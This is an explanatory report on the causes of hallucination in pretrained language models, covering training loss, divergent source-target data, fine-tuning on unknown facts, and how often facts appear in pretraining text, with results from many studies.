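# Why pretrained language models still hallucinate: training data, diversity and model size

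## What is a hallucination, and what does pretraining teach a model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting what is likely to come next, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. They nearly always write fluently, but some of what they write is false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title and year, all of them wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

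OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short account for general readers, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Plausibility matters because a wrong date in a well-formed sentence can mislead a reader, while gibberish does not. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) observe that hallucination was not a major problem for the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it, because they mostly produced gibberish.

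### Next-token prediction

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The name DEEPSEEK becomes four tokens: D, EEP, SEE and K. This helps explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials when asked how many Ds the name contains. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each token that could come next.

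During pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, the model learns to predict the next token in a text. If the text is "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019" and each word is one token, the model receives "The" and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, "first". It does the same for "The first", and so on to the end of the sentence. At the last step, a probability of 0.5 on "2019" gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, put the scale of pretraining at trillions of tokens, gathered automatically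 from the web.

The average charge is the cross-entropy loss. If a text x occurs in the training distribution with probability p(x), and the model assigns it the probability p̂(x), the loss is

L(p̂) = −Σₓ p(x) log p̂(x)

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

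The formula depends on how often a text occurs and how probable the model makes it, but not on whether the text is true. Suppose that nine in ten of the training texts that begin "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in" continue with 2019, and one in ten continues with 2021, which is false. A model that assigns 0.9 to the right year and 0.1 to the wrong one has an average loss of 0.33 at that token. A model that assigns 0.99 to the right year and 0.01 to the wrong one is more truthful, but its loss is higher, at 0.47. If the proportions in the text were reversed, training would push the model to favour 2021. In general, the loss is lowest when p̂ equals p. Kalai and Vempala describe pretraining as maximising the likelihood of the training text, or equivalently minimising the KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical.

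A program generates text by drawing a token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Even when the model predicts well, this process can produce false statements. Kalai and Vempala's example begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", with "salad" as another option, is predicting well, because people do write such things. But a program that makes up a sentence like this by drawing one likely word after another will almost certainly describe a lunch that never took place.

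This does not yet show that pretraining must produce errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free text would generate no falsehoods. But they prove that a finite amount of training text does not prevent errors, even if all of it is true.

Kalai and Vempala argue that, statistically, predicting one token at a time is not what makes models hallucinate. People often suspect it because a model might begin a sentence, such as "Adam Kalai was born on", that it has no way to finish truthfully. But the loss on a document is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so training on next tokens and training on whole documents have the same objective. Kalai and Vempala allow that the computational limits of the transformer, the network design behind most current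 models, could still make a bad opening hard to complete truthfully.

### Base models, fine-tuned models and assistants

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it first on example answers and then with rewards, often based on human ratings. The chatbots people use are assistants, but much of the theory of hallucination concerns base models.

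In research from about 2019 to 2022, "pretrained model" usually meant a model that others had pretrained and researchers then fine-tuned, or trained further, for one task. The standard example is *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). Its best system started from the weights of BERT, an early pretrained model from Google, and was then trained on about 204,000 BBC news articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary. For comparison, the researchers trained another transformer on the same articles from random weights. Their finding that pretrained models wrote more faithful and more factual summaries meant that starting from BERT's weights had helped. Both networks had 12 layers, so the improvement came from BERT's earlier training and had little to do with size.

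In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found that pretrained summarisers hallucinate less than those without pretraining. This is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's proof that pretrained models must hallucinate under certain conditions, because the summarisers work from an article, while the proof concerns base models that write without a source.

### Faithfulness and factuality

For a summary, faithfulness means agreement with the source text that the model received, and factuality means agreement with the world. For a while, some researchers treated the source itself as the "fact" and so used the two words as synonyms. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) followed Maynez and colleagues in distinguishing the two.

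The Ebola sentence above adapts an example from that survey. The source passage says that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready within the year, although clinical trials have begun. One summary dates the Ebola approval to 2021, which is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source. Another summary reads "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." This is an extrinsic hallucination because the passage does not mention China, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

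An extrinsic addition can be true. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article doesn't mention the year of the election, but one of their systems, fine-tuned from an early GPT model, wrote of the "2016 London mayoral election" in its summary. The year was correct, and the model had evidently learned it in its earlier training. However, the same summary got the candidate's name wrong, calling him "Zac Goldwin". Three annotators checked each of 2,500 summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and the BBC's own journalists. The systems hallucinated in more than 70% of their summaries, mostly by adding material, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. Maynez and colleagues accepted true additions as background knowledge that makes a summary richer, but Ji and colleagues noted that most researchers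 still treated them with caution because a reader cannot check them against the source.

An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", the answer is factually correct but still counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

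### Competing definitions

Assistants often answer without a source to work from, which leaves it unclear what their answers should agree with. Bang and colleagues propose the model's own training data. By their definition, a statement that any part of that data supports is not a hallucination, even if it is false. If a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date, and they class it only as a failure of factuality. If the same model describes a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, it hallucinates. They separate the two problems because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less without knowing anything more, whereas fixing outdated knowledge requires new information. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same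 distinction.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *HALoGEN*. They count any claim that conflicts with established knowledge or lacks support in a supplied source as a hallucination, and only then ask where it came from. The training data may have contained the correct fact, the error, or neither. Some non-existent software packages that models recommended were already in the training text, so Bang and colleagues would not count them as hallucinations.

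Kalai and colleagues work with plausible falsehoods, wherever they come from. The three definitions give different verdicts on the same outputs:

| Output | Lacks support in the training text or the prompt | False, or unsupported by a given source | Plausible falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim copied from the training text | No | Yes | Yes |
| An answer that has gone out of date since training | No | Yes | Yes |
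| A description of a bookstore that does not exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A true detail added to a summary | Yes | Yes | No |

The narrow definition is hard to apply because it requires knowing what the model trained on, and developers of leading models seldom publish that. Bang and colleagues address this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about things they made up. This is a workable test, but for most of what people ask a chatbot, it can't determine whether an answer is a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues face a related problem with claims that nobody can verify. To keep the rule clear, they count all such claims as hallucinations, though they admit that this would include a new idea for a research paper.

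Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that these disputes are about which reference to use. For example, a model might read a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, reply that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher on summarisation may call this a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering may not. Liu and colleagues want every test to specify what counts as true, what the model can see, and which source prevails in a conflict. An output then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. This is a useful convention, but they also want to reserve the word for errors in a model's internal picture of the world, excluding confident guesses that training has encouraged. Their formal test cannot separate the two, because it checks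 only the claims, and a guess and a mistaken belief can produce the same sentence.

The broad sense is the most useful for studying causes, because the narrow one would rule out false training text from the start. In this report, a hallucination is therefore a fluent, plausible statement that is false or that the given source does not support. If a task supplies a source, as summarising does, even a true statement counts as a hallucination when the source does not support it. In tasks without a source, a false statement counts whether the model invented it or copied it. The mathematical results concern plausible falsehoods and assume error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues note that, under this assumption, their bound is the same for their definition and the narrow one, because wholly true text cannot support a false statement. This report uses "extrinsic" as Ji and colleagues defined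 it, although Bang and colleagues now use it for output inconsistent with the training data.

### The causes as they looked in 2022

Ji and colleagues divided the causes of hallucination into causes in the data and causes in training and decoding, the step at which a model chooses its words. The first data cause they listed was source-reference divergence, where the target text in a training pair contains information absent from the source. The second was duplicated passages, which bias a model towards repeating memorised phrases. They also cited work by Parikh and colleagues in which models hallucinated after training on data with very little divergence, so data could not be the only cause. The encoder, the part of the network that processes the source, may learn wrong correlations. The decoder, the part that generates the output, may draw on the wrong passage and mix up two similar people,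 and random choice among likely words may add further errors. A model always continues correct text during training but continues its own output in use, so an early mistake can grow, a problem called exposure bias. Parametric knowledge, the facts stored in a model's weights, may also override the source. This scheme suited systems that turned one text into another, but it has no separate category for the post-training that makes an assistant or for the tests developers use to choose between models. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, spread the causes over six stages of development, including fine-tuning and evaluation, and Kalai and colleagues now attribute the persistence of hallucination largely to evaluation.

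## Do training answers that go beyond their sources teach a model to invent?

Ji and colleagues thought that training data cause hallucination mainly through source-reference divergence, in which a training target contains information that its source does not. The standard example is WikiBio, a dataset of short biographies from Wikipedia. Each source is an article's infobox, the small table of facts beside the text, and each target is the article's first sentence. A model trained on these pairs learns to write the sentence from the table.

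*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) discusses the entry for Michael Dahlquist. His infobox gives his dates and places of birth and death, his occupation and his instrument. The article's first sentence adds that he "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm", but the infobox doesn't mention Silkworm or any other band.

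Training penalises a poor prediction of "Silkworm" as much as a poor prediction of "drummer". The model can copy "drummer" from the infobox, but it has no way to work out the band. It can memorise the link between this drummer and Silkworm, which won't help with anyone else. The pattern that carries over to new people is that sentences about drummers often name a band, and some bands come up more than others.

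Suppose that 60 in every 100 training sentences about drummers name a band missing from the infobox, and that no band accounts for more than three of the 60. The loss is lowest when the model gives a probability of 0.6 to naming a band and, once it has started to name one, at most 0.05 to any particular band. Given a new drummer's infobox, a program that always takes the most likely continuation will name a band every time, because 0.6 is greater than 0.4, but it will be right about one time in twenty at best. Although all the training sentences are true, the model has learned when to name a band without learning which band is correct.

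Dhingra and colleagues asked three crowd workers to judge each WikiBio pair of infobox and sentence, and the majority found extra information in 62% of the sentences. This figure is rough because the workers sometimes disagreed about what a reader can reasonably infer from an infobox. Their agreement score was 0.30, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

BLEU, a standard automatic score for models, made the problem worse. It counts the word sequences that an output shares with the target sentence. Dhingra and colleagues wrote an output that falsely put Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead, and it scored 0.79, while a sentence that correctly described him as a drummer from Seattle scored 0.73. Developers who used BLEU to choose between models could therefore pick the one that invents more.

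Models do not reproduce every addition, though. Dhingra and colleagues also asked workers to compare model outputs with the original Wikipedia sentences, and told them to penalize any information that was not in the infobox, even if it was true. The workers preferred the output of the best system, which could copy words directly from the infobox, to the sentences it had learned from.

### Careless pairing and tasks that invite additions

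WikiBio diverges because its makers paired texts that nobody had written as source and summary. The same is true of XSum, the collection of BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues used. Its one-sentence "summaries" are the introductions that journalists placed above their articles, and an introduction often contains something the article doesn't repeat. Better pairing or careful editing can remove this kind of divergence.

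In other tasks, this divergence between source and answer is harder to remove. Ji and colleagues call this kind innate, and their main example is open-ended conversation. An engaging reply may include an opinion, a story or a related fact that isn't in the conversation so far, and many different replies to the same message can be equally good. As with Silkworm, a model trained on such replies can learn that people add things, but the conversation doesn't determine what they add.

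Summarising falls somewhere in between, because a good summary uses its own words. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) forced systems to depart increasingly from the source's wording and had people check the results. Faithfulness generally fell, but the rate depended partly on the training data. Some of the risk of invention therefore comes from the task itself, and the data can increase or reduce it.

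### Do models copy the fault or amplify it?

If models learn from their training targets to add unsupported material, they should add it about as often as the people who wrote the targets. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check both the journalists' sentences and the summaries from four systems. They counted a hallucination only where all three annotators had marked the same word. By this standard, 76.9% of the journalists' sentences contained one, compared with 73.1% to 79.3% of the summaries from each system.

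The totals are close, but the mix of additions and contradictions differs. Additions appeared in 73.1% of the journalists' sentences and in 63.3% to 71.5% of the systems' summaries, so no system added material more often than the journalists did. Contradictions of the article appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' sentences and in 16.9% to 19.9% of the summaries. Some of the journalists' cases were harmless, such as writing "President Obama" where the article mentions Obama and the presidency without connecting them. Divergence can account for the additions but not for the extra contradictions, which Maynez and colleagues blamed on the systems' weak grasp of the document as a whole. The system with a mechanism for copying words from the article made the fewest additions and the most contradictions.

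This comparison is only suggestive, because all four systems learned from the same divergent data. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked directly whether the data or the models cause hallucinations in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*. They audited three collections of conversations written by crowd workers. In the best known, Wizard of Wikipedia, one worker asks about a topic and another, the "wizard", replies using a passage from Wikipedia.

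Two linguists judged 200 of the wizards' replies and found unsupported material in 62.0% of them. Of all the replies, 42.3% mixed supported and unsupported material, and 19.7% had no support at all. Crowd workers judged 4,000 replies and found unsupported material in 74.4%. In the other two collections, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, the linguists found it in 66.5% and 63.9% of replies.

In each collection, more than half of the hallucinated content consisted of opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which Dziri and colleagues counted because the passage did not support them. The numbers therefore don't show that most of the replies were false. But a harmless sentence from a person can become false when a model learns it. For example, a chatbot that says it loves surfing has made that up, even though the worker who wrote the same thing may well have meant it.

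Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on each collection, and the linguists judged 200 replies from each. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, amplified the fault when trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. It produced unsupported material in 81.2% of its replies, 19 percentage points more than the wizards. 66.0% of its replies had no support at all, compared with 19.7% of the wizards', and 15.2% mixed supported and unsupported material, compared with 42.3% of the wizards'.

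Dziri and colleagues suggested several reasons without testing them, including exposure bias and the way the program chose its words. When choosing each word, their program kept only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.6. If a model gives a word that begins a personal story a probability of 0.62, this setting removes every alternative, so a habit found in 62% of the training replies appears in all of the output.

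One of the three models, CTRL, did better than its training data. It was a version of GPT-2 whose training replies were labelled for how objective they were and how closely they followed the passage. When asked for objective, supported replies on Wizard of Wikipedia, it produced unsupported material in only 36.0% of them. Another 42.0% kept to the passage but ignored the conversation, often by copying large parts of the passage. Labels can therefore help a model separate supported replies from invented ones, but on the other two collections CTRL did about as badly as the human writers.

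### What happened when researchers cleaned the data

A stronger test is to remove the divergence and train again. For *ToTTo*, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) started with Wikipedia sentences that a program had matched to tables by shared numbers, shared cell entries or links. These raw pairs diverged so much that *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) later used them as an example of noisy training data. Parikh and colleagues had annotators highlight the cells that supported each sentence and delete every phrase that the table did not support. One sentence, for example, said that the sprinter Gabriele Becker had won a German under-23 title. The table didn't include that title, so the annotator cut it and kept only her two events at the 1995 World Championships. Deletions changed 85% of the sentences and shortened the average sentence from 26.6 tokens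 to 15.9.

The resulting training set had about 120,000 pairs with very little divergence. Evaluators judged 93.6% of the human-written sentences to be faithful, but only 76.2% and 73.6% of 500 outputs from two models fine-tuned on the cleaned data. For example, one table showed that the rugby team Western Province lost 17–6 to Transvaal in the 1939 Currie Cup, but a model wrote that Western Province had won and that this was the first Currie Cup.

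Parikh and colleagues took this as strong evidence that models hallucinate even when their training targets are faithful. It is good evidence, but the targets were somewhat less faithful to what the models received, because the annotators had seen the whole table and the models were given only the highlighted cells, their headers, and the page and section titles. Of 100 sampled sentences, 12 needed background information. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) describes an election table from which a model invented a candidate's share of the vote. When the researchers added the cells with her vote share and party, the model no longer invented the figure. So some of the remaining errors on ToTTo still came from a gap between source and target.

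ToTTo does not show how much the cleaning helped, because Parikh and colleagues did not report human judgements of models trained on the raw pairs. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) make that comparison for conversation in *FaithDial*. They paid ten trained workers to edit the wizards' replies in Wizard of Wikipedia so that the passage supported them. Where the passage had no answer, the wizard had to say so. In one conversation, a person afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The original wizard claims to love it. The edited one explains that it is a bot and cannot surf, then uses the passage to describe surfing.

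The workers changed 84.7% of the replies, and a check of 500 edited replies found that 94.4% were faithful. T5, a model from Google, hallucinated in 55.8% of its replies after training on the original conversations and in 23.2% after training on the edited ones, even though the edited set was only about a third as large. Training on FaithDial also reduced hallucination on other material. On TopicalChat, a T5 model trained on FaithDial hallucinated in 41.0% of its replies, compared with 71.4% for one trained on TopicalChat itself.

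People made these judgements, which matters because the automatic detector detected much less hallucination. Dziri and colleagues trained the detector on the edited data, and it put the hallucination rate of the FaithDial-trained T5 at 4.3%.

The human judgements from all of these datasets can be set side by side:

| Training data | Human-written targets with unsupported content | Model outputs with unsupported content | Reported by |
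|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 76.9% | 73.1–79.3% | Maynez and colleagues |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 67.0–81.5% | Dziri and colleagues |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 65.2–79.0% | Dziri and colleagues |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 36.0–81.2% | Dziri and colleagues |
| ToTTo (edited) | 6.4% | 23.8–26.4% | Parikh and colleagues |
| FaithDial (edited) | 5.6% | 19.9–24.2% | Dziri and colleagues |

The tasks, models and judging rules differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The large gap between the edited and unedited datasets agrees with FaithDial's direct comparison that divergence causes a lot of hallucination. But with nearly all the divergence removed, these models still hallucinated in a fifth to a quarter of their outputs.

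### When the addition is true

Cleaning also removes additions that were true and useful. Maynez and colleagues defended such additions, arguing that an engaging sports report, for example, reflects an understanding of the game. They assumed that the journalists' additions were generally correct. The systems' additions were mostly not correct, though pretraining helped a little: 6.6% of the additions from their BERT-based system were true, compared with 2.2% for the system that could copy words but had no pretraining.

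FaithDial suggests that removing unsupported additions from training conversations harms engagement less than one might expect. On a scale from 1 to 4, judges' engagement scores for T5's replies rose from 1.72 to 2.33 after the model was trained on the edited conversations. The wizards in those conversations could still ask questions and express views that the passage supported. On TopicalChat, however, the model trained on FaithDial was less engaging than the one trained on TopicalChat's own conversations, scoring 2.20 against 2.56.

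An addition is safe when the person who adds it knows it is true. The BBC journalist who put "2016" into the sentence about London's mayoral election knew when the election was. The training pair contains the year but not the journalist's reason for being sure of it. The pair can teach a model to add something true if the model already learned the date in pretraining, but otherwise it can only teach the model to guess.

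### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

The same problem can arise without any source text. When developers fine-tune a base model on questions and answers, the knowledge stored in its parameters takes the place of the source. If the person who wrote an answer used a fact that isn't stored there, the answer again goes beyond the information available to the model.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They first asked the model each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. When asked where Benedict is, for example, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but the right answer was Hubbard County. About 36% of the facts in their dataset were unknown. They then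 fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each resulting model on questions outside its training set.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After five to ten passes through the data, when its test accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and accuracy had dropped by more the more unknown facts there were. A simple formula fitted the results well:

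accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the number of known examples the model has learned divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. By this formula, a model that has learned a training set of only known facts scores about 44%, and one that has learned an even mix scores about 36%. Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from the training set, but by less.

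Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers that its knowledge does not support. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead proposes that learning new facts makes the model forget old ones. One of Gekhman and colleagues' own results fits this explanation better. When they trained the model only on unknown facts, its accuracy on facts it had known firmly was 95.6% at the best stopping point but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. The model had to answer every question, so a greater tendency to guess cannot explain the drop.

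Other work also suggests that facts can interfere with each other. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites research in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. *PRISM* (2026) cites a study by Ghosal and colleagues in which training on poorly stored facts led models to give generic but plausible answers, even when they had stored the correct answer.

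Researchers can measure whether training also makes a model guess more often only if the model can leave questions unanswered. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". The model was then right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, and further training no longer reduced this accuracy. But at the best stopping point it answered only 58.7% of the questions. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

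In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) trained a small model on answers that may require knowledge it lacks. They had Meta's LLaMA 7B and the larger LLaMA 13B answer a set of trivia questions, and replaced each model's wrong answers with "I don't know". They fine-tuned the small model on each set of answers. Training on the larger model's answers led to 125% more wrong answers on average than training on the small model's own.

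Wee and Baghdadi took this to confirm the hypothesis, but the small model also gave 11% more right answers and said "I don't know" less often. Over the five reported rounds of training, the total numbers of extra right and extra wrong answers were almost equal, at just over 3,900 each. The larger model's set contained fewer examples of "I don't know", which by itself could have taught the small model to answer more often. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can change how readily a model declines to answer, but not that unfamiliar facts caused the change.

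### Tests on current instruction data

These experiments used short factual questions, but developers train assistants on long, varied answers. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took the finding into account for its Llama 3 models in 2024 by keeping fine-tuning examples in line with what the models had learned in pretraining. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on real instruction data. They fine-tuned two recent open models, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, on 3,468 English prompts and answers written by volunteers for the Open Assistant project.

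They split each answer into separate claims and had another model write five questions about each one. The base model then answered every question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two of its questions drew an answer that supported it and no more than two drew one that contradicted it. For Qwen, about 79% of the claims that required knowledge met this test, so even in ordinary instruction data, about one such claim in five went beyond what this small model could reliably recall.

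In their most controlled test, Becker and colleagues kept the prompts and the number of refusals fixed and varied only the share of known claims in the training answers. They then asked each version of Qwen for biographies of 500 people:

| Known claims in the training answers | Claims in the biographies that evidence supported | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
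| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 |

The jump in refusals, from 13 to 214, is good evidence that unknown claims teach a model to answer when it shouldn't, since all three versions had seen the same number of refusals in training. Training answers in which half the claims were unknown did about as much harm as answers in which all were, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear pattern. But Becker and colleagues tested only one model, and the training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the all-known version and 12.6 in the all-unknown one.

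The full method, which rewrites each training answer to remove the unknown claims, shows the same trade-off. It raised the supported share of claims in Qwen's biographies from 36.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 56.2%. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but supported claims also halved, and the model refused to write biographies for 252 of the 500 people, up from 4. Most of the refusals were for people the ordinary version had made things up about. Scores for coding, mathematics and following instructions changed little.

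A simpler remedy, training Qwen on answers it had generated itself, made it no more factual than ordinary fine-tuning did. Such answers should stay within what the model has already learned, but they may also contain its mistakes, which could explain the result. Using a much larger instruction dataset did not help with the biographies either.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to a finished assistant, because fine-tuning on example answers is only one stage of post-training. Becker and colleagues also tested the versions of OLMo 3 that its developers released after each stage. After fine-tuning, evidence supported 30.7% of the claims in the model's biographies, and it refused 9 of the 500 requests. After the later stages, which trained it on preferences between answers and then with rewards, evidence supported 51.8% of the claims, and it refused 229 requests. Later training can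 therefore undo some of the damage, though again largely by making the model refuse. A model can also get an answer wrong when it has the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to tell similar scientists apart, and many errors remained even where a model correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts.

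## How do frequency and variety in the training text decide which facts a model learns?

Fine-tuning can teach a model to state facts it never learned. Which facts it did learn depends on the pretraining text, especially on how often each fact appears and in how many different wordings.

### The long tail

Writers mention a few subjects constantly and most subjects hardly ever. If one ranks subjects by how often a large body of text mentions them, the frequency of the subject at rank k is roughly

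f(k) ∝ 1/k^α

This is a power law, called Zipf's law when it describes words and topics. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) estimated the exponent α at 1.23 for 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. At that value, the tenth most common concept appears about one seventeenth as often as the most common, and the thousandth about one five-thousandth as often. A single exponent is only an approximation, since the estimates ranged from about 1 for broad fields to 3–4 for niche topics.

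Rarely mentioned subjects form the long tail, which contains most subjects. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing a model's knowledge back to its training text, divides Wikipedia's subjects into a head, a torso and a tail by how many links point to them. The torso and tail together contain 99.7% of the subjects. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that mentions in the training text of the open model OLMo 2 are similarly uneven, and that a model with 163 million parameters cannot reliably learn facts from the tail by training on natural text alone.

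In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how the accuracy of several open models on trivia questions changes with the number of training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

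The counts are rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. But counting documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than counting documents that mentioned either one. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither the number of documents about the subject nor the number that mentioned the answer still predicted accuracy. A model seems to need text that connects Dante with Florence, rather than just more text about Dante.

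To check whether questions about obscure subjects are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues gave the questions to human annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia text. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. To test for a causal effect, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web corpus, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. On questions that had lost only a few, the two models did about equally badly. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model also had less training overall, but this is still much stronger evidence than a correlation.

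Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is easier to obtain, the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions about subjects of widely varying popularity. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. On those 4,000, two smaller open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%. Popularity mattered less where a model could guess. A model can often guess a country from a name, and when asked about colours, models often answered "red". Some right answers about obscure subjects are therefore lucky guesses, and guessing also produces plausible wrong answers.

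Both teams doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They didn't expect more web text to help much either, because facts that were rare in one of their five training corpora were usually rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

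### Newer results on frequency

The link between frequency and accuracy also appears in more recent models. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) counted how often subjects were mentioned in the public training text of models such as OLMo 2, and found higher accuracy for those mentioned more often. They also tested different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about "Jack Back", one of his pseudonyms. In a preliminary test on PopQA, changing the name led to inconsistent answers in 23.7% of cases. Small spelling changes did the least harm, while initialisms, such as NYT for The New York Times, were especially difficult.

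Accuracy rose with both the frequency of the name in the question and the total frequency of all the subject's names. So text about "David Guetta" may help a little with questions about "Jack Back", but not enough to make the two names interchangeable. This evidence is correlational, because Nishida and colleagues did not retrain any model with different text.

Frequency also matters when developers continue to pretrain an existing model on new documents. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), the best predictor of whether a model learned an updated fact was how often its earlier training text had mentioned the subject. Models briefly learned facts about frequent subjects and then lost them, and they made little lasting progress on rare ones. A low loss on a document doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about it. In one run, a Llama model with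 a billion parameters trained on the same documents 100 times. Its loss fell and levelled off early, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave the model the original passage up to the answer, then either let it continue the text or asked for the answer directly. To test recall, they asked four questions about each fact without the passage. Two followed Wikipedia's order, and two reversed it. For example, a model might be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not, in reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

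OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, among the strongest models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. The share of facts stored was only a few percentage points lower for obscure subjects than for popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25%. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

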